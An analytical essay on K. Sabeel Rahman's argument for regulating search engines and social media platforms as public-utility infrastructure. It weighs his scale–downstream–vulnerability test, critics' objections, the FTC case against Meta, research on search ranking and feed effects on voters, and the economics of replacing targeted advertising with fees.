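# K. Sabeel Rahman on regulating search engines and social media as infrastructure

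## Why does Rahman call Google and Facebook infrastructure?

K. Sabeel Rahman, an American law professor at Cornell, argues that Google, Facebook and a handful of other technology firms own infrastructure that public life depends on, and that the law should treat them much as it once treated railroads and telephone companies. His book *Democracy Against Domination* (2017) distinguishes democracy from rule by a benevolent master, a distinction he also draws in his work on technology. He was president of the think tank Demos from 2018 to 2021, then worked until 2023 at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal regulations for the White House.

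The central text is Rahman's *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018), a short essay in the Georgetown Law Technology Review. It concentrates on Google, Facebook and Amazon and sorts their power into three kinds (transmission, gatekeeping and scoring). It does not appear in the 2021 volume *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*, where a reader might look for it. Rahman published two companion papers, also in 2018. *The New Utilities*, in the Cardozo Law Review, is the longest of the three and works out the general theory for banks, internet providers and platforms, meaning online services through which other people publish, find or sell things. It had circulated since June 2017 under the title "Private Power, Public Values". *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, turns the theory into a method for any industry, including the water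 supply of Flint, Michigan, and adds that regulators themselves should answer more directly to the public.

### The public utility tradition

Public utility law puts public duties and limits on firms that control essential services. The phrase "public utility regulation" now suggests electricity bills and rate hearings, but Rahman recalls in *Monopoly Men* that it meant more to the reformers of the Progressive Era, roughly the 1890s to the 1920s. They wanted checks on any private owner who had come to control a basic necessity, such as telephones, transit or water.

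*The New Octopus* starts from Louis Brandeis's worry that railroads, finance and oil had become indispensable while staying in private hands (Rahman, 2018). Brandeis, a reforming lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, called this problem the "curse of bigness". Railroads were the main example. A farmer with only one line within reach of his wagon had to accept its terms or not ship. The railroad could also ruin him without raising its prices overall, by giving his neighbour a better rate. Common carriage, the duty to serve all customers without unfair discrimination, was a response to both dangers.

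Rahman draws a complaint about power from this history. He thinks domination, or having to live under someone else's arbitrary control, is wrong even when the controller behaves well. In *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, Rahman and Zephyr Teachout (2020) give examples in which price hardly matters. Before the American Revolution, the Crown's postmaster would refuse to deliver newspapers that favoured the revolutionaries, and cheaper postage would not have helped their publishers. Western Union bought more than five hundred rival telegraph companies and then began to give its own clients preference. In 2019 Facebook announced a change to its policy on fact-checking political advertisements, and candidates and parties had to rethink their plans at once. Nobody had voted on the change, and Facebook could have reversed it the next week. Rahman and Teachout think the announcement had more effect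 than any recent ruling of the Federal Election Commission.

This way of thinking had largely disappeared from American law by then. The Regulatory Review's *Reviving the Law of Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022) traces the change to the last third of the twentieth century, when both parties came to distrust public administration and to trust markets to regulate themselves. Antitrust survived, and McNish (2026) finds that the dominant view still treats the problem with large technology firms as anticompetitive conduct, which antitrust should address instead of regulation. If the measure is what consumers pay, a free search engine gives them little to object to. The editors of Boston Review (2015) likewise observed, in introducing an earlier essay by Rahman on Amazon, Uber and Airbnb, that such companies hardly seem to raise a concern when judged by market prices and consumer welfare.

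### The test

Plenty of firms are powerful, so Rahman needs a way to say which ones count. Frank Pasquale's 2017 review for Jotwell quotes the definition from the Cardozo article. Goods and services are infrastructure if they meet three conditions together:

- **Scale.** They have "scale effects in their production or provision", which suggest a need for some degree of concentration in the market or the firm.
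- **Downstream use.** They "unlock and enable a wide variety of downstream economic and social activities" for those who have access.
- **Vulnerability.** They place users "in a position of potential subordination, exploitation, or vulnerability" if someone curtails that access.

The definition includes scale because people can need a good without depending on any one seller. People need food more than they need a telephone, but a town can support several bakers, so if one turns a customer away, the customer can go to another.

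The Yale essay shortens the conditions to "scale, necessity, and vulnerability". This is not quite the same test, because a service can enable many activities without being necessary to any of them if another service enables the same ones. Much of the dispute over whether Facebook is infrastructure is about this difference, while the case for Google Search is easier to make.

A plumber whose customers find her through Google Search can illustrate the argument, though the example is not Rahman's. The first factor is scale. Google has to crawl and index the web whether a thousand people search it or a billion, so the cost per search falls as the number of searches rises. Each search also produces data about which results people click, which helps Google improve the results and attract more searchers. Pasquale describes this loop as self-reinforcing. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust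 Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* notes that two federal judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search and advertising markets. The rulings confirm that these markets are concentrated, but scale may explain less of Google's dominance than it seems to if Google kept its position partly by breaking the law.

Downstream use is easy to show for Google. Plumbers get calls, patients find clinics and students find sources through its search engine, and Google did not have to plan for any of these uses in particular.

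Vulnerability depends on whom one counts as a user. Someone who dislikes Google's results can switch to another search engine in a few seconds. But if Google moves the plumber from the first page of results to the fourth, switching to Bing won't help her, because her customers still use Google. Google Search therefore passes the test mainly because of the people who need to be found.

Netflix (again, not Rahman's example) arguably fails the test. It has scale, since a series costs the same to make for one million viewers as for a hundred million. But people mostly just watch the series, and few other activities depend on it. A subscriber who loses the service loses some evenings' entertainment and can buy more from a competitor. The failure is only arguable because the studios that sell to Netflix are in a weaker position than its subscribers, though their problem looks more like the ordinary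 one of facing a powerful buyer.

Facebook is an intermediate case. Rahman and Teachout say that Google and Facebook now serve many of the functions once served by the post office, the telephone company and the public square. They cite surveys and press reports from 2016 to 2018 in which two-thirds of Americans got news on social media and people spent nearly two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. But heavy use alone doesn't make a service infrastructure, since people spend hours on Netflix too. Better evidence is that millions of people belong to Facebook groups where they plan activities and share jobs and protests. Those are downstream uses in Rahman's sense, and an organiser shut out of the group loses a way to reach people and plan with them.

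### The economist's version

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova, developed a theory of infrastructure before Rahman did. He published his economic account in 2012 and restates it in *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs* (networks, platforms and utilities). Frischmann counts a resource as infrastructure if it meets three conditions. First, many people can use it at once without using it up, at least over some range of demand. Second, society wants it mainly as an input to other productive activity. Third, it can be used to produce a wide range of outputs, including public and social goods that nobody sells.

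Frischmann identifies a gap between what users will pay for infrastructure and what their use is worth to everybody. Suppose a volunteer runs a website that explains housing benefits. In a prominent position, the site is worth $50 a month to her and $5,000 a month to her readers, who pay nothing. A payday lender would get $500 a month from the same position. An owner who sells the position to the highest bidder will sell it to the lender, because the volunteer will offer at most $50, even though her use has a social value of $5,050. Frischmann calls such benefits to third parties spillovers, and they are his main economic reason for wanting owners to share many kinds of infrastructure on nondiscriminatory terms.

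Rahman would also want the volunteer protected, but his concern would be that the owner could take away her position at will and answer to no one. He would have that concern even if the owner had given her the top spot. His theory therefore covers different things from Frischmann's, which counts languages and the oceans as infrastructure. Rahman's theory gives no reason to regulate them until somebody gains the power to cut other people off.

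Frischmann's economic account of infrastructure overlaps with Rahman's political one. Frischmann also supports network neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour some traffic over other traffic, because it restrains social control by owners who know what their users are doing. But his account fits Google and Facebook awkwardly. His model is the electricity grid, which serves a toaster and a computer alike and leaves the choice to the customer. A search engine cannot treat all pages alike, because its service is to rank them. Rahman sees this as a reason to worry about the firm that does the ranking.

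### Is Facebook really essential?

Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of technology regulation, replied to Rahman's Boston Review essay that internet giants come and go. AOL looked unassailable in the late 1990s, as did MySpace and BlackBerry in the mid-2000s, and many people who invested in them came to regret it. If regulators had declared any of these firms a utility, he argued, they might have kept it alive past its time. As evidence, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines. It let the incumbents run a cartel, closed off new routes and drove up fares until reformers in President Carter's administration, backed by liberal Democrats, got rid of it. Thierer had already warned more generally, in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities*, that if regulators treat today's leading social network as an essential facility, the regulation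 itself may make it irreplaceable.

Thierer's prediction has held up poorly for Google and Facebook. More than a decade later, Google still leads in search and Facebook has not collapsed as MySpace did, although TikTok has since become the kind of competitor to Facebook that Thierer had in mind. His reasoning also has a gap, because people can depend on a service even when the firm providing it is replaceable. Farmers along a bankrupt railroad still needed the track, and users who moved together from MySpace to Facebook exchanged one owner for another. Thierer can fairly reply that an owner who fears replacement has a motive to treat users decently, but this protects users less when replacement is slow. AOL took years to decline, and a shop that disappears from search results this month still has to pay rent next month. His warning about entrenchment is harder to answer, but it concerns the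 remedy. Facebook could be infrastructure even if regulating it as a utility would make things worse.

Susan Crawford, a Harvard law professor, wants utility regulation for the companies that sell internet access but objects to calling Facebook a utility. She rejects the idea that using Facebook has become "effectively essential", as the Benton Institute's summary of her commentary puts it. Her worry in *Calling Facebook a Utility Would Only Make Things Worse* is partly tactical. If Congress wrote one set of loose rules on neutrality and privacy for both platforms and access providers, the access providers would escape the stricter utility law that already existed for them. She also sensibly treats internet access as the greater need, since a household without it cannot reach Facebook, a bank or a job application, while plenty of adults manage without a Facebook account. Rahman and Teachout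 call Google and Facebook "unavoidable to anyone who wants to participate in modern markets and social life". That is too strong for Facebook, though it holds up better for particular groups, such as small firms and campaigners whose audience is already there.

### Monopoly and dependence

A federal court has since examined how replaceable Facebook is, though for a different legal purpose. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly in "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary of the decision, the FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of whether it held one when it made the purchases,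 and failed to do so.

The FTC's case against Meta depended on how the court defined the market. In a monopoly case, a judge first groups a product with its close substitutes, then assesses the firm's power within that group, usually from its market share. The FTC wanted a market of apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube as well. Kellogg Hansen (2025), the firm that represented Meta, lists the evidence that persuaded him: field experiments, usage data, platform outages and India's ban on TikTok, all of which showed people moving in large numbers between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Friends' posts had given way to "short unconnected videos recommended by AI", as Boasberg wrote in the opinion quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*.

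The FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026. In August Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

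Some of this counts against Rahman's argument. Viewers who open TikTok when Facebook goes down are not very vulnerable to losing Facebook. A feed made mostly of recommended videos is also less like a telephone network, and more like Netflix, than a feed of friends' news was.

But market share is not always a good measure of dependence. Suppose a community theatre has 9,000 followers on Facebook and none anywhere else. If its audience switches to TikTok during an outage, the usage data will show a successful substitution, even though the theatre has no way to reach anyone there. If Facebook closes the theatre's page for good, the theatre cannot move its followers to another platform, whether Facebook has 90% of the market or 30%. Conversely, a company with 95% of the market for online crosswords might be a monopolist, but hardly anyone would depend on it.

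An FTC win would not have settled Rahman's question either. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that antitrust actions against the big technology companies would not directly change their rules of access or their control over speech. If the FTC had forced Meta to sell Instagram, the theatre would still have reached its followers on whatever terms Facebook set.

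## How do search engines and social media feeds exercise power?

In *The New Octopus*, Rahman names three ways a platform can set terms for the people who depend on it. Transmission power is control over the channel through which goods or data travel. Gatekeeping power is control over the point where people enter a network that the firm does not own. Scoring power is control over the ratings that others use to make decisions. Rahman gives Google Search and the Facebook News Feed as examples of gatekeeping.

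### Channels and scores

Railroads had transmission power, and Rahman's main modern example of it is Amazon, whose logistics network carries other firms' goods to their customers. Sellers who depend on the network pay for shipping, but Amazon also decides where their products appear in customers' searches and can see which products sell. Rahman mentions studies suggesting that Amazon uses this data to identify successful products and undercut them with its own brands. Internet providers have the same kind of power over data, since they can block or slow a video service or give a rival's traffic priority.

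The categories overlap more than Rahman acknowledges. Amazon's control over its search results fits his own description of gatekeeping, although he classifies it as transmission. The distinction matters because another carrier might help a seller harmed by Amazon's delivery terms, but a seller harmed by its search results has to find other customers.

A score has force only because other people act on it, so scoring power does not require control of a channel or a gate. Rahman's examples are software that employers use to identify applicants likely to quit or cause trouble, risk assessments that judges use for bail and sentencing, and the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, financial firms gamed the rating agencies into marking toxic mortgage securities AAA. In hiring, the danger grows with the number of employers who buy the same product. An applicant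 rejected by one firm can try another, but if twenty firms use the same screening software, one low score may rule her out at all twenty.

Rahman warns that these scores carry over racial and gender bias from the data behind them, so an employer might screen out women who are likely to become pregnant. He thinks this lets firms discriminate in a way that would normally be illegal in the workplace itself. That overstates the gap in the law, because American discrimination law covers hiring too. The software mainly makes discrimination harder to catch, because the applicant never meets anyone and the employer may not know why her score was low.

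### Control without ownership

Rahman sees Google as having "a form of control without complete ownership" over the web, because most people reach the web through Google Search or YouTube's suggestions, even though anyone can publish a page without Google's permission. Technologies that seemed bound to spread power out have concentrated it, which he calls the paradox of technological power.

Suppose Google changed its ranking formula to favour pages with video. Among a thousand independent recipe websites, those with video would gain visitors and the others would lose them. Within a year or so, most of the surviving publishers would be filming their cooking. Google would have changed what they all produce without owning their sites or giving them any instructions. Because the sites would still have separate owners, platforms can appear "diffuse, decentralized, and thus unproblematic", as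 Rahman writes in the abstract of his Georgetown essay.

Rahman says a hidden or arbitrary change in ranking can decide whether a media company survives. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate, the psychologist Robert Epstein (2023) reprints figures from about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first page of results received 91.5% of the clicks, and the last result on that page received 140% more clicks than the first result on the next. A publisher that slips from the bottom of page one to the top of page two can therefore expect to lose more than half its clicks.

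Readers have less chance of noticing, because they see only the results and have no list of what dropped out. On Facebook they have not even typed a query to judge the results against, so the company has more to decide. Rahman and Teachout point out in *From Private Bads to Public Goods* that Facebook's design choices determine whether users see more video or more text, and more from friends or more from organisations' pages. Facebook also decides how to rank pages that ask their followers to organise relative to pages that ask less of them. Because of that ranking, a tenants' union could lose much of its audience without breaking any rule.

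*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* describes a 2014 study in which Facebook employees and academic collaborators removed emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and emotionally negative ones from others'. The users' own language changed to match, and critics objected that nobody had asked the users for consent.

### When Google writes the answer

Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. Rahman's 2018 essays predate these summaries, but the summaries fit his account of gatekeeping and arguably strengthen it. A summary draws on publishers' pages and may satisfy readers without a visit, so a publisher can rank first and still lose its audience.

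The Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. At these rates, a thousand searches would send websites roughly 90 visits with summaries and 150 without.

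Some of that gap probably arises because Google shows summaries more often when people type full questions, many of which have short answers that a searcher could have read off the results page anyway. But even half the gap would hurt a publisher that earns its money from advertising on each visit. These publishers resemble Amazon's sellers in Rahman's account, who supply the products that Amazon learns to replace. Google has one reason for restraint that Amazon lacks, because its summaries will get worse if publishers stop writing.

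Readers who are given a single answer can't compare it with others. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested answer boxes and voice assistants on 1,736 Americans and concluded that a supplied answer can shift opinions and voting preferences. But the participants were choosing between two candidates for prime minister of Australia, and people are easily swayed on a question they have never thought about. The better-known research on search rankings has the same weakness.

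### Could a search engine swing an election?

Rahman says studies confirm that subtle changes in how Google ranks results about candidates, or in which users Facebook reminds to vote, can alter voting behaviour enough "to swing many elections". The Google example matches an experiment from 2015, and the Facebook example matches one from 2012.

Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the first, published as *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015). They asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, because few Americans would have a view. Participants read short biographies, stated a preference, and then spent up to fifteen minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same thirty web pages, but one group saw pages favourable to Gillard at the top, another saw pages favourable to Abbott at the top, and a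 control group saw a balanced order. The researchers then asked participants for their preference again.

In the largest American experiment, with 700 people in each group, Gillard's support rose from 317 to 489 among those shown a ranking that favoured her. Abbott's rose from 384 to 472 among those shown a ranking that favoured him. Epstein and Robertson divide the combined gain (260) by the combined starting support (701) to get 37.1%. They call this figure "vote manipulation power" and treat it as the share of undecided voters whom a biased ranking can sway.

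The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that nobody would bias a search engine towards both candidates at once. She is right that one manipulation would not move 37% of people. Relative to the control group, which drifted towards Gillard on its own, each ranking moved 18 or 19 people in every hundred. But each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes. So 37 percentage points is a fair estimate of how far the lead would move among voters like these, even though Epstein and Robertson describe the number wrongly.

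Real voters are seldom like these participants. Epstein and Robertson knew this, and they repeated the experiment in India during the 2014 general election, with people who had not yet voted and three candidates they had heard of. Vote manipulation power fell to 10.6%. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the group. She traces the claim of "20% or more" in the paper's abstract to a calculation that left out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson excluded them because they reasoned that a real search engine could learn not to show such people the biased ranking.

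Epstein also often cites a figure of 80% "in some demographic groups". It comes from moderate Republicans in the American sample, one of many subgroups that he and Robertson examined. With enough subgroups, a few will show extreme results by chance.

The basic effect does seem to be real. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication from 2024, reports that researchers have fully or partly replicated it multiple times. A gain of 2% to 4% would decide many close races. But these experiments measured what people said they would do just after a search, and nobody checked how they voted. The effect would have to last until election day, despite rival campaigns, among people who mostly know the candidates already. The manipulation also wasn't especially subtle, since it reordered nearly all thirty results. In the first American experiment, a quarter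 of the people who saw a biased ranking noticed the bias, but nobody did in the third, after the researchers disguised it by moving one opposing result up to third place.

### Facebook's voting message

The Facebook experiment has better evidence about votes, because the researchers checked official records. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million American users saw a message at the top of their News Feed encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 others saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message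 with pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people responding to their own message and 280,000 through their close friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found an increase of 0.24 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimate that this amounted to 270,000 extra votes.

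These messages went to supporters of every party. To help one candidate, Facebook would have to remind only that candidate's supporters, a tactic that the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls "digital gerrymandering". George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. By a rough estimate using the 2012 rate, Facebook could produce that many votes by reminding about 224,000 of one candidate's supporters, before counting any effect on their friends. A two-point lead would be much safer, because even if every voter used Facebook and the influence of friends tripled the effect, reminding one half of an evenly divided electorate would move the margin by less than half a point.

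The phrase "many elections" therefore overstates the effect of voting reminders, though they could decide a very close election. Neither experiment showed Facebook favouring a side. Rahman thinks it is bad enough that the company could choose on its own to favour one, and that outsiders would have trouble finding out.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Rahman claims more broadly that feeds ranked for attention give people content that confirms and sensationalises their biases, which splits the public into "filter bubbles". The evidence is fairly good for the part of this claim about what people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared tweets selected by engagement-based ranking with the latest tweets from accounts that users followed. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt better about their own political side and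 worse about the other.

It is less clear whether such reactions last. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but the change had no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users less content from politically like-minded sources. As *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes, this did not produce the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes either. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with YouTube recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation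 systems has limited polarization effects*, although their finding covers only the short term.

A seven-week field experiment on X (formerly Twitter), summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), complicates these results. Researchers randomly assigned active users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative opinions, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. People who saw it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

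That asymmetry is a reason to interpret the 2020 results carefully. Guess and colleagues removed the ranking for people who had lived with it for years, and the same change had no effect on X. Their result is therefore compatible with an earlier effect that persisted after the ranking was removed. Still, the X experiment found no change in which party people identified with or in their hostility to the other side, so it falls some way short of showing a change in votes.

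*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested whether changing how feeds are ranked could reduce polarisation. It recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and gave some of them one of five alternative rankings. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth added news. The paper reports that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement. If so, the companies have some freedom in how they rank posts, and divisive feeds are partly their choice.

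All these experiments changed what some readers saw and left publishers alone. If Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, newspapers and campaigns would start writing for the new formula, like the recipe sites that took up video. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this limit about the 2020 feed study, which could not detect effects on readers that come from publishers changing what they produce. An experiment on a small sample of readers cannot measure those effects, because too few people see the new feed for a newspaper to change its headlines.

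## Why does he want to change the business model and not moderate content?

Rahman prefers structural regulation, meaning rules that change what a firm may own, do or earn money from, so that it has less reason to behave badly. He contrasts it with managerial approaches, which rely on people to continually supervise the firm's conduct. People who worry about how Facebook ranks posts often want this kind of supervision. For example, the company might hire more moderators, or Congress might set up an agency to audit its algorithms. Rahman draws the distinction on pages 246 to 250 of the Georgetown essay and again in *The New Octopus*.

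A managerial regulator of Amazon, for example, would check whether the company was unfairly placing its own brands above other sellers' products, and would have to keep checking as millions of rankings changed. Rahman suggests a structural rule that would ban Amazon from selling its own goods on its marketplace. An inspector would then only need to check who owned the goods.

### The limits of supervision

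Rahman takes the idea of an expert agency seriously, but he thinks its success would depend on the "skill, commitment, creativity, and independence" of its staff, and that firms would usually be several steps ahead of them, especially if the firms could make money by getting around the rules. His Yale essay still keeps regulators alongside structural limits.

In their 2020 paper, Rahman and Teachout add two objections to platforms moderating content themselves. The first is the scale of the task. Meta (2026) counted 3.58 billion daily users of its apps in December 2025. If each wrote one comment a day and Meta judged 99.9% of the comments correctly, it would still make about 3.6 million mistakes a day. The second objection is that staff judge speech inconsistently and by standards that depart from First Amendment principles.

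Better software could reduce mistakes. Simons and Ghosh (2020), in *Utilities for Democracy*, describe how Facebook already uses algorithms to predict which posts are hate speech or misinformation and push them down the feed. But software can't settle what counts as hate speech, and it doesn't change how the company makes money. Removing an inflammatory post doesn't change the formula that will promote the next one. Cohen, in *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, treats the tracking and advertising systems themselves as a form of content governance.

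Rahman and Teachout go too far when they say that structural rules would avoid "the thornier questions of content moderation". A death threat is just as frightening on a site without advertisements, and somebody still has to remove it. Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, argues in a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that social media and search engines have to regulate content in some way.

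Structural rules need some supervision too. If Congress banned targeted advertising, an official would have to decide whether an advertisement shown to everyone in Toledo was targeted. Rahman's distinction is therefore one of degree, but it still matters because a regulator can answer that question once and apply the answer for years.

### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook's best-known attempt to supervise itself is the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Facebook removes their posts or leaves up posts they object to. Facebook must follow the board's rulings on those posts, but not its advice on general policy.

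Balkin, writing before the Board opened, did not object to it in theory. But he expected it to hear only a tiny fraction of disputes, and it would have no authority over the advertising system, data collection and manipulation of users' behaviour that he called Facebook's crown jewels. He warned that it could become "a digital Potemkin Village". Rahman and Teachout use the Board as their example of a managerial solution for much the same reason.

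The Board may still be useful as a source of information. Paul Gowder, in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, observes that people with a complaint have a reason to tell an adjudicator about it, and that the adjudicator's decisions can inform the public, regulators and the company. That could help a managerial regulator who would otherwise struggle to learn what happens inside the firm. But it does little about Rahman's objection that the company can change its rules at will, as Meta did in January 2025 when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

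### Should platforms have duties like a doctor's?

Balkin himself proposes making platforms "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must by law act in a client's interest because the client has to trust them. A doctor who learns that a patient gambles compulsively may not sell the patient's name to a casino. Balkin would impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on companies that collect personal data. Facebook could perhaps still advertise running shoes to runners, but a duty of loyalty should stop it from aiming casino advertisements at people who seem addicted to gambling.

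This is more selective than a ban on all targeting, and Balkin does not expect it to work alone. He would combine it with competition law, to create many smaller platforms with different rules. He would also make American platforms' legal immunity for what their users post conditional on accepting the new duties. He expects even modest duties to force companies to change their business models, so he and Rahman want some of the same results.

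Rahman and Teachout accept that fiduciary duties are closer to utility regulation than self-regulation is, but they doubt that the duties would achieve much while data mining remained so profitable. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, share this doubt and add that the proposal could make people complacent about the platforms' structural power.

A doctor's patients, or their insurers, pay for treatment, but advertisers pay for Facebook, so its conflict of interest comes from its main source of income. A judge who interpreted loyalty strictly might outlaw most targeted advertising, while a lenient one might leave the business much as it is. Rahman has a fair reason to want legislators to make that choice openly.

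Balkin also has a good objection to the utility model. He thinks the best argument for the model is that it could replace advertising with a monthly fee, but he worries that adopting it concedes there will only ever be a few large companies. He would prefer a wider mix of services, some of them funded by subscriptions. Rahman and Teachout reply that breaking up the companies would not be enough, because the smaller companies would still depend on advertising. Balkin agrees that many small Facebooks would each surveil their users, so he wants privacy law as well.

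### What advertising does to a public space

Rahman and Teachout identify five features of a public sphere that depends on targeted advertising: surveillance, efforts to maximise the time users spend on the platforms, inflammatory content, unstable rules and individualised treatment. They trace all five to how Google and Facebook make money.

The argument is simplest for surveillance. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so the platform gains by learning as much as it can about each user, on its own service and elsewhere. It also gains when users stay longer, because they see more advertisements and leave more data, which improves the targeting. People share inflammatory posts more, and sharing keeps people on the site, so the platform has a reason to promote such posts even if nobody at the company likes them.

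Individualised treatment follows less directly from advertising. Targeted advertisements differ from person to person by definition, and Rahman and Teachout say users get the illusion of a shared space when each sees a different one. But personal feeds are also useful for other reasons. Netflix recommended different films to different subscribers for years before it carried advertising. Targeting advertisements and personalising feeds are closely connected at Meta, which told investors in January 2026 that it was merging large language models with the systems behind its feeds and advertisements so that it could tailor feeds to people's personal goals.

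Rahman's argument is weakest where it links the business model to unstable rules. Facebook can change its rules overnight because a private company controls them, and it could still do so if it charged fees. Rahman and Teachout say that no contract can bind Facebook to stable rules. If so, banning targeted advertising would remove one of Facebook's motives for changing the rules but not its power to change them.

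To show how funding shapes a service, they imagine a public library that lives on targeted advertising. It would install listening devices to learn about its readers and try to keep them inside as long as possible. It would put the most outrageous books at the front, in place of serious history and fiction, and encourage shouting rather than whispering. Readers who knew the library was recording every page they turned might avoid pamphlets critical of the government. Replacing the librarian, or appointing a board to hear complaints about her, would not help much, because the library would have the same incentives whoever ran it.

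Rahman and Teachout would ban targeted advertising on essential platforms and expect the companies to charge fees instead. The library analogy is a good argument for the ban but a weaker one for the fees. Most people like libraries partly because they are free, and an entry fee would turn some readers away.

### Would it cost only $25 a year?

Rahman and Teachout think the fees would be modest. They divide Facebook's annual revenue, over $55 billion, by its roughly 2.2 billion users and get $25 per user. That was a reasonable first estimate for 2018, but it is now too low. Meta's 2025 revenue was $200.97 billion, including $196.18 billion from advertising. Dividing the total by 3.58 billion daily users gives $56 per user. Annualizing Meta's second-quarter 2026 results gives about $68.

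The new figure isn't exactly comparable with the old one. It covers Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook, and it leaves out people who use the apps less than daily, whose fees would lower the average. A regulator might also let Meta recover only its costs. Meta spent about $96 billion on its apps in 2025, or $27 per daily user, which is close to the original estimate. So the fee could still be modest if nearly everyone paid it.

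But nearly everyone would not pay it, and the average hides large differences in what users are worth. The annual filing from Meta puts 2025 revenue at $78.9 billion for the United States and Canada, $46.6 billion for Europe (including Russia and Turkey), and $75.5 billion for everywhere else. Meta does not give matching numbers of users, but population figures set rough limits:

- **United States and Canada.** About 384 million people live there. If all of them used Meta's apps every day, revenue would come to $205 each. Many don't, so the figure per user must be higher.
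- **Europe.** The same calculation for about 830 million people gives $56 each. This is also a minimum, and Russia blocks Facebook and Instagram.
- **Everywhere else.** Even if every North American and European used the apps daily, about 2.4 billion of the daily users would have to live elsewhere. Revenue there is therefore at most about $32 each.

These figures are approximate because Meta sorts revenue by the advertiser's address. For example, revenue from a Chinese shop that advertises to Americans counts towards Asia. Correcting for such shops would widen the gap, while correcting for American firms that advertise abroad would narrow it.

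A uniform fee of $56 would therefore be a bargain for Americans but expensive for many others. Someone living on $3 a day would need nearly three weeks' income to pay it. Regional prices would be fairer, but to replace the revenue Meta now earns in North America, each person there would have to pay at least $17 a month, or more than $800 a year for a family of four. Today, advertisers who want to reach rich users in effect subsidize the service for poor users.

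People who could afford the fee would also be worse off if others left. The community theatre with 9,000 Facebook followers could easily pay $56, but it would lose half its audience there if half its followers refused to pay. Facebook would then be worse infrastructure by Rahman's test, because it would enable fewer of the activities that make it important.

### Attention without targeting

The ban would still let platforms sell advertisements that everyone sees, or that match the page they appear on. These could keep the service free, or at least lower the fee. But they would also give platforms a reason to hold users' attention, because a platform can show more advertisements to a user who stays longer.

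Rahman and Teachout's own historical example suggests that banning targeted advertising would do more about surveillance than about inflammatory content. They compare Google and Facebook with the *New York Sun*, which began selling for a penny in 1833 because merchants' advertisements covered much of its cost. They note that the *Sun* had to obey libel law, whereas a federal statute protects platforms from liability for most of what users post. But the *Sun* knew almost nothing about its individual readers, and in 1835 it still ran a famous series of articles about winged people living on the moon, because sensational stories sold papers.

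A flat monthly fee weakens the incentive to keep people on the service, since a subscriber who stays for another hour brings in no more money. It doesn't remove the incentive, because people cancel services they rarely use. Balkin points out that a subscription service could still collect data and sell it to other companies, so he would combine any switch to fees with strict limits on collection. Rahman and Teachout expect companies to lose interest in data once they can't use it for advertising, which seems optimistic when they could still sell it.

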